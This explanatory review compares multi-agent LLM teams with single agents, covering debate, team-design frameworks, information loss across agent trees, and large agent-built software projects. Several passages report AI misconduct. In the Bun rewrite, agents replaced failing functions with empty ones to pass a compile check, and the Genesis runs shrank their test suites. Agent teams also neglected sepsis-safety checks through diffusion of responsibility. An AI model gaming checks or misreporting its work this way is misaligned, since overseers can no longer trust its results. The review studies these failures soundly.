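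The averages have some exceptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored 45.8 per cent at the largest budget and the single agent scored 42.8. But Gemini uses different amounts of its thinking budget in different setups. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 217 and 286 visible thinking tokens when it worked as a single agent, and about twice as many when it worked as a sequential team. The single Gemini agents usually did better on MuSiQue when Tran and Kiela asked them to consider several interpretations before answering, so debate may have helped partly by making Gemini think more.

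More thinking did not help the sequential team, however. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 correctly only as a team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names as the single agent. On the 72 questions that only the team got right, this breadth had often brought up an answer that the single agent never thought of. On the 124 that only the team got wrong, it had usually drifted away from the question. In 23 of those, the team had written down the right answer while thinking but left it out of its final response.

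### Where the information argument stops

Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context it came from, which explains why dividing a question is risky. Suppose the answer depends on whether two facts agree, and each is equally likely to be true or false. Someone who knows both facts knows the answer. A message that accurately reports only one of them contains no information about the answer, so its writer has to know why the other fact matters.

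To find out when a team could still outperform a single agent, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen received. The single agent did better when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with blanks or random words, but the sequential team did better at 70 per cent. Deleting tokens produced no clear reversal, and when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

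Both systems worked from damaged text, so the team won by making better use of what was left, perhaps because it worked in smaller steps. But agents don't normally read text with 70 per cent random words. Irrelevant sentences are a more realistic problem, and the team never outperformed the single agent when those were added.

The argument also does not apply when agents collect new information. In the finance tasks, each agent ran its own searches, so its report could contain facts that no agent had in its context at the start. A single agent could have run the same searches, but the comparison would depend on how many searches each system can run within its budget, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not rule out that a team could win by using a larger budget.

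### Teams designed by software

The agent teams in Kim's study and in Tran and Kiela's had fixed structures. Other researchers have built software that designs a team for each task, which should in principle divide the work better. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these frameworks with self-consistency, here a vote among five answers from one model. The table shows the results for GPT-5. Each row gives the best of the six frameworks, and costs are for the whole test.

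| Task | Five answers and a vote | Best framework |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software issues) | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |

Self-consistency beat the best of six frameworks on three of the four tasks, even though picking the best framework afterwards favors the frameworks. Many of them also cost far more than self-consistency, up to about 20 times as much with GPT-5. Part of that cost is the search for a design, which someone with millions of questions would pay for only once.

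The mathematics problems are the main exception. One framework raised GPT-5's score by 4.3 points at eleven times the cost, and another raised it by 3.7 points at 1.3 times the cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 26.2 to 34.5 per cent at almost the same cost, although the researchers ran that test just once. GPT-4o, which solved fewer than 5 per cent of these problems, did not benefit.

Most of the frameworks hardly divided the work, and their teams were mostly expensive versions of the voting method they were compared with. In DyLAN, agents with roles such as physicist and chemist all gave the same answer immediately on more than 90 per cent of GPT-5's questions. When Jwalapuram and colleagues replaced these specialists with identical general assistants, accuracy rose by one point. AFlow searches through many possible designs, but half of its 14 final designs just ran the same prompt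 three times and combined the answers.

The audit is weak evidence against splitting problems, because most of the teams it tested did not split them. But it shows that the software available in 2026 was bad at finding useful ways to divide a problem. Christiano's original question requires workers to find the division themselves.

### A division designed by people

Jwalapuram and colleagues also wrote 588 problems that are easy to divide. Each contains tables of share prices over 30 days and a list of what two to six investors bought and sold. Every investor has one unfinished trade in the same company. The question is which investor could have completed their trade first, or last, at a price that gives a certain overall profit.

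To answer, an agent has to look up the prices of each investor's finished trades, add up the profits, calculate the price needed in the last trade and find the dates when the shares reached it. The steps for each investor have to be done in order, but the investors' calculations are independent until the final comparison.

The researchers designed a team for this structure. One agent reads the problem and lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, another agent extracts the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations using only those extracts. An ordinary computer program passes the work between the agents, runs the investors' calculations in parallel and compares the results.

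| Model | Five answers and a vote | Team designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0%, $478 | 96.5%, $555 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1%, $15 | 36.1%, $5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1%, $170 | 22.6%, $245 |

The best automated framework reached about 63 per cent with GPT-5, for $910. With splitting, GPT-5 gained almost 40 points from a starting score of 57 per cent, the largest gain in any of these comparisons at nearly equal cost. This conflicts with the idea that teams stop helping above 45 per cent.

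GPT-4o kept making mistakes in retrieval and arithmetic, and Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before a team can help it. That is plausible, but their test gives little evidence of where that level is. Under both conditions, GPT-4o did no better than naming an investor at random, which would be right about 25 per cent of the time. If each problem takes, say, 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets 7 per cent of steps wrong will solve fewer than a quarter of the problems, however well they are divided.

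It is also unclear how much of GPT-5's gain comes from having several agents. The team had a procedure that people had written for this exact kind of problem, and a program that kept track of every investor and compared dates without error. The five-answer baseline had neither. A single GPT-5 with the same procedure and the ability to run code might have done nearly as well.

### How much reaches the top of a tree

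In a tree of agents, findings can also disappear at each level. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how many findings reach the agent at the top, called the root. Suppose an agent that receives b findings passes on each with probability C × b^(−δ). The constant C is the chance of passing on a single finding that has no competition, and δ describes how quickly findings crowd each other out. If N findings go through k levels of agents, with equal groups at each level, the expected number that survive is

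C^k × N^(1 − δ).

One agent could read all 100 findings, or ten agents could read ten each and report to an eleventh. In the second case, each agent has a shorter context, but every finding has to survive two levels instead of one. The crowding factor is 10^(−δ) at each level, so across both it is 10^(−δ) × 10^(−δ) = 100^(−δ), the same as for the single agent. In this model, the shorter contexts therefore don't help, and the extra level reduces survival by another factor of C.

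He measured the constants in 600 logs of research agents that searched the web. When a search returned just one result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57.1 per cent of the time, so C is 0.571. He estimated δ at 0.34. In another set of logs, about one instruction in sixteen from one agent to another went wrong, which slightly reduces the yield of an extra level further. With these values, one agent passes on about 12 of 100 findings, and a two-level tree passes on about 6.

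The estimated loss per level is probably too high, because He's method counts every ignored search result as a lost finding, even though a good research agent should ignore results that don't help. He acknowledges that the size of this effect is unknown. Reports from other agents are also likely to get more attention than raw search results, because the reports are written to answer a specific request.

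In He's account, a tree improves integrity. The root keeps its context for the whole task, so a false finding that enters it can affect everything afterwards. If each item has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a root that reads 100 findings has a 13 per cent chance of reading no errors, compared with 82 per cent for a root that reads ten summaries. Taking both effects together, He calculates that two or three levels are best for most tasks, and that the best number grows very slowly with task size.

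This calculation assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than one finding is. But an agent that reads a false finding can repeat it in its summary. If agents repeated every such error, the root of the tree would be no freer of errors than the single agent. The benefit depends on how often agents notice or drop false findings, which He did not measure.

Trees can also save money on large tasks, because a single agent rereads its growing context at every turn. Above about 400 findings, He estimates that a two-level tree delivers more than one agent for the same money. In 7,244 logs of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the typical session contained only 22 to 40 tool results. Agents delegated work to another agent in 7.8 per cent of sessions, usually near the start, and were no more likely to delegate as their context filled.

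### When a tree of votes beats one strong agent

A tree can also combine several answers to the same question instead of different findings. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) study yes-or-no questions that each agent answers only slightly better than chance. Agents vote in small groups, each group sends its majority answer up a level, and this repeats until one answer is left.

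An agent that is right 55 per cent of the time has an edge over chance of 10 points, the difference between 55 per cent right and 45 per cent wrong. A majority vote of three independent agents multiplies a small edge by about 1.5. Two things reduce this gain. If a recipient misreads a message with probability e, the edge shrinks by the factor γ = 1 − 2e. If the agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, part of the vote is only one opinion repeated. For groups of three, each level multiplies the edge by

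α = γ × (ρ + 1.5 × (1 − ρ)).

With 5 per cent of messages misread and a correlation of 0.2, α is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so the edge grows with each level, toward a limit. With 15 per cent misread, α is 0.98, so the edge shrinks at every level and a deep enough tree does no better than a coin toss. This abrupt change at α = 1 is the "phase transition" in the paper's title.

Each new level of the tree triples the number of agents and multiplies the edge by α, but the same budget could instead let one agent think longer. While the edge is small and the budget is large enough to cover the messages, the tree does better if tripling a single agent's computation would multiply its edge by less than α. In the example, this means the single agent's edge would grow by less than 26 per cent.

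Liu and colleagues also prove that without a limit on context, an ideal central agent that reads every answer does at least as well as any tree. In their theory, trees are useful only because a context window holds a limited number of messages. A chain that passes an answer along gets worse with each handoff unless its agents add new evidence.

The theory gives a clear, testable condition, but Liu and colleagues have so far checked it only in simulations that follow its assumptions. They suggest that it explains the losses Kim and colleagues reported, but they haven't measured γ or ρ for any of those teams. The theory also describes agents who all answer the same question, so it fits debate and self-consistency better than it fits a team that divides a financial analysis into parts.

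### Why the studies disagree

Anchan and Sen argue that much of the disagreement arises because each study holds constant something that another varies. Studies even differ on what counts as a single agent. Jwalapuram and colleagues' single-agent baseline takes a vote over five answers, while Tran and Kiela count several independent answers and a judge as a team.

Unequal spending probably accounts for some of the reported gains, including part of the gain on Kim's finance questions. It cannot explain why teams often did worse despite spending more, as in Minecraft and in most of the audit. It also explains little of GPT-5's improvement on the investor problems, where the successful team cost only 16 per cent more than the baseline.

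Long contexts are a weak explanation for the differences here, though they matter in some tasks, as the ledger test showed. Tran and Kiela's questions are short. Jwalapuram and colleagues describe their investor problems as heavy on context, and in one place mention more than 50,000 tokens, but their own statistics give an average of about 4,300, which GPT-5 can normally read without trouble. The single agent more likely made mistakes in the many small calculations, or skipped some of them.

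Whether a team outperforms one agent depends heavily on the type of task. Kim and colleagues tested the same models and structures on finance and Minecraft tasks and got opposite results. It is harder to predict which tasks will suit a team. Their complexity score is almost identical for the two benchmarks (0.407 and 0.419), and they based it partly on how much worse teams did. They attribute the difference in results to how easily each task divides, which they judged from the logs after seeing the results.

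How a task is divided can decide the outcome, even when the task divides easily. With GPT-5, the automated teams scored between about 20 and 63 per cent on the investor problems, while the team designed by people scored 96.5 per cent. The model and the problems were the same, so neither the type of task nor the length of the text can explain the gap. To separate the benefit of the division from the benefit of the procedure and the program, researchers would have to give a single agent the same procedure, program and budget.

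## Software projects built over many agent sessions

Each investor problem would easily have fit in one agent's context, but a large software project doesn't, so developers keep it in files and spread the work over many agent sessions. In each session, an agent starts with an empty context, reads a progress file, the latest test results and some of the code, does one piece of work, and leaves a record for the next session. This is a relay, though often many agents work at the same time.

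### Agents with job titles

Early systems imitated a software company. In MetaGPT, from 2023, an agent acting as product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager lists the tasks and an engineer writes the code. In ChatDev, from the same year, agents with titles such as chief technology officer and programmer design, code and test the software through conversations in pairs. The programs were usually small enough for one agent to write without dividing the work into roles.

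Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined failures in seven frameworks for agent teams, including these two. Human experts identified 14 types of failure from the records of some runs, and a language model then labelled a larger collection of 1,642 records. The table gives each type's share of all failures found.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
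| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task description | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Between agents (32.3%) | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
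| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Few of these failures look like handoff loss. Lost history, restarted conversations, unasked questions, ignored input and withheld information add up to about 15 per cent of failures. The most common failures, such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop, can also happen to an agent working alone. Researchers would have to label single-agent runs of the same tasks in the same way to find out which failures come from splitting the work. The shares also count failures rather than failed tasks, so a common type may do less damage than a rare one.

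*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of the failure types (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) arise only when agents share one process, not when each has its own context. Together they make up about a fifth of the failures. But agents in separate contexts can still duplicate each other's work, as they did in the project described next.

### A compiler written in 2,000 sessions

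Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), gives an unusually detailed account of a large project. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one from scratch, without internet access. Each copy ran in a loop:

- It started in a fresh container, an isolated workspace with its own copy of the project.
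- It read the instructions and progress files, chose a task, and claimed it by adding a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program git forced the second to choose another.
- It did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and deleted the claim.
- The session ended and the loop started a new one.

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents generated 140 million tokens, 140 times the size of a million-token context window. An average session therefore cost about $10, produced 70,000 tokens and added about 50 lines to the final program. If all 16 agents ran continuously, the average session lasted a little under three hours.

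The finished compiler had 100,000 lines. It could build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates coding.

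Splitting the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could choose a different one. Splitting stopped helping when the agents turned to the Linux kernel, which was one large task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

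In the relay with ten-minute turns, 41 players never found one faulty line. In Carlini's project, software did much of the searching before an agent had to understand the code. This method missed some bugs at first because some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Carlini needed another technique to find those pairs.

Progress slowed again near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests for every change, but they did not fully solve the problem. The agents also never got the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs under its 32-kilobyte limit. Their version was more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The code the compiler produced was also slower than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

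Carlini had a plan for the whole project, though none of the agents did. Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the agents' environment, including the idea of using GCC to divide up the kernel. As with CrowdForge's news story, someone without a short time limit worked out how to divide the work so that short turns were useful.

### What tests and version control pass on

Agent sessions pass work to later sessions mainly through the repository. It can hold a practically unlimited amount of information, but a new session only needs to open the files relevant to its task. Git keeps earlier versions with a short message about each change, so agents can work on separate copies, merge them and undo mistakes.

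Tests record what the program is supposed to do, so an agent taking over the project can learn it from them. Fixing a failing test is often a fairly self-contained subtask, because the goal is definite and the test shows when it has been met. Passing tests let an agent change code without knowing everything its author knew. Over hundreds of handoffs, only automated checks can keep old mistakes from accumulating.

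Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, studied how work survives turnover among agents. In their system, EvoX Genesis, directories have context files that set out what their code must do and how other parts may use it. An agent receives the context files from the top of the project down to its own directory. It can give smaller pieces of the work to agents in subdirectories. It returns its changes to the agent above, which tests them and accepts or rejects them. The system then discards the conversation of the agent that made the changes.

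Genesis also built a C compiler from scratch in 219,676 lines of Rust. It took 1,019 agent episodes over 123 hours and cost $44 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model. Carlini's compiler cost about 450 times as much, but the two are hardly comparable because Carlini's can build Linux, while the largest real program Huang and colleagues report compiling is the database SQLite.

At one point, the Genesis compiler handled 61 of 100 randomly generated test programs correctly. Repairs raised this to 93, and the other seven also timed out with an established compiler. All 93 still passed after a later revision. About 92 per cent of the episodes contributed changes that remained in the project's history, but a change stays there even if later agents replace all of its code.

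New work sometimes broke earlier work. During one stage of another Genesis project, a graphics renderer, the agents fixed 39 failing test pages but broke five that had passed. They could see this because they reran the same full set of tests.

The most ambitious use of existing tests may be the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, for around $165,000. The agents first wrote a guide to translating each common pattern, so that agents that never communicated would make the same choices. One agent then translated each file, two others with fresh contexts looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The 16,000 compiler errors that followed became a list of jobs, grouped by file. Bun's tests, which contain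 more than a million checks, are written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without translation. All of them passed before Sumner merged the code.

Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner told them to make every part of Bun compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem went away within hours.

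The tests may also change. Huang and colleagues continued work on a second compiler in two separate runs, one with the original model, GLM 5.2, and one with DeepSeek, each starting from the files alone. The DeepSeek run finished by passing all 1,820 cases in one test suite, but the suite had begun with 1,870. Some of the test changes were clearly justified, since 190 of the 275 failures in an early log came from a mistake in how the test program compared outputs. But the GLM run kept a different selection of 1,448 cases, so the two final scores do not show which model did better.

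Even a reliable test suite covers only what somebody thought to test. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes rewriting the service that customers use to reach Claude. Claude wrote the first version of the core in about a week. Checking it was harder, because users of a live system often depend on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic checked the new service against the old one, and teams of agents tracked down the differences. As with Carlini's use of GCC, this worked because there was an existing program to compare against, so the method can't be used for a program that has no predecessor.

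### Who chooses the next task

Carlini's agents had no manager and usually took whatever problem seemed most obvious. The same approach failed at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Lin reports that agents of equal status coordinated through a shared file, which each had to lock before changing. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Removing the locks fixed the waiting, but the agents made small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts.

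Cursor then divided the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, with sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without considering the rest of the project, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This way, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. The browser's size shows that the agents could keep working together, but Lin gives no test results to show how well they built it.

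The difference from Carlini's project may lie in the tests. A long list of failing tests divides the work and shows when a hard problem remains unsolved. Without such a list, an agent has to plan, and Cursor's planners, unlike Turkomatic's crowd workers, had time to explore the whole project first. Cursor also tried another layer of management, an agent that checked and combined everyone's work, but dropped it because it held the other agents up.

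### How many agents

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the size of a team from 1 to 32 agents on eight small applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and kept the roles, instructions and model the same. As the team grew, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents on seven of the applications and six on the other, and then rose. Total tokens rose throughout.

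It would be easy to read this as showing that eight agents are the best team, but it does not. If a team of n agents uses T(n) tokens in total, the quantity that reaches a minimum is T(n)/n. Suppose that

T(n) = 64 + 10n + n²,

in thousands of tokens, where 64 is a fixed cost for the project, 10 is each agent's own work and n² is the cost of coordination. One agent uses 75,000 tokens. Eight agents use 26,000 each, the lowest average for any team size, but 208,000 in total, which is 2.8 times as much as one agent. The average falls at first simply because more agents share the fixed cost, and it would do so even if the additional agents contributed nothing.

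Wu and colleagues did not report the quality of the applications at each team size, so nobody can tell whether the larger teams' token use improved the results. In a separate comparison on five applications, they did measure quality. A team with a central coordinator completed 84 per cent of the required functions, against 51 per cent for MetaGPT, but used four times as many tokens. They also compared the team with Claude Code, which they treated as a single agent, on almost equal budgets. The team completed 85.7 per cent and the single agent 82.0, a small difference for five tasks, and the team took about a third longer. These applications needed only about 7,400 tokens each, so the results are weak evidence about projects too large to fit in a context window.

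### Problems that nobody owns

Cursor's agents left the hard problems to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar effect, diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem than they would alone.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445.

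Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude agents write a program to catch sepsis cases, working either alone or as a team of a manager and eight programmers. Each programmer wrote one part, and the programmers could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with the two weakest models.

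A second task, recommending news articles, involved a tradeoff between the number of views and the share of misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. More capable models were therefore not consistently better or worse in teams, and a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other.

Another model read the agents' logs to look for a cause. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix this when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points. This fits diffusion of responsibility well, but it is a correlation, and the model had each run's outcome when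 it read the logs. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any part of it. This combination brought teams close to the single agent for nearly every model and task. Either change alone was less dependable. On a third kind of task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought teams of Claude Opus 4.1 above the single agent's ethics score.

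The safety score does not measure overall success. A program that treats fewer patients misses more cases of sepsis but saves more money, so the teams did not necessarily write worse programs. Splitting the work changed which goal took priority when the two conflicted. Each programmer could finish an assigned part correctly while nobody checked what the parts did together. The remedy was to let one agent see the whole system.

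### The missing solo run

None of the large projects had a control in which one agent worked with the same budget. Sixteen agents working for two weeks use 32 weeks of labour, which would take a single agent more than seven months of consecutive sessions. A single agent might need far less labour because it would never overwrite another agent's fix, or specialised roles might be worth the duplicated effort. Carlini's project therefore shows that agents who each see a small part of a program can build a large one, but not how much extra work the splitting caused.

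The savings that developers report come from comparing agents with people, not a team of agents with one agent. Sumner thinks that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo estimates that a team at OpenAI used agents to build a million-line product in a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand. Both figures are guesses, because nobody did the same work by hand.

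One long-running agent can also produce substantial software. In *Ginux*, Kurtzer describes an operating-system kernel that an agent wrote in eleven days as a single continuing task. The kernel can start a version of Linux's ordinary programs, but it remains a research prototype with narrow hardware support. Kurtzer set the architecture and milestones. Because both the program and the amount of human guidance differ from those in Carlini's project, Ginux cannot serve as the missing control.

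Huang and colleagues ran each of their projects only once, but they plan smaller experiments. Some will compare agents that delegate with agents that coordinate as equals, and fresh sessions with persistent ones, in all four combinations. Another will keep the code the same and vary only the notes and context files that the next agents inherit.
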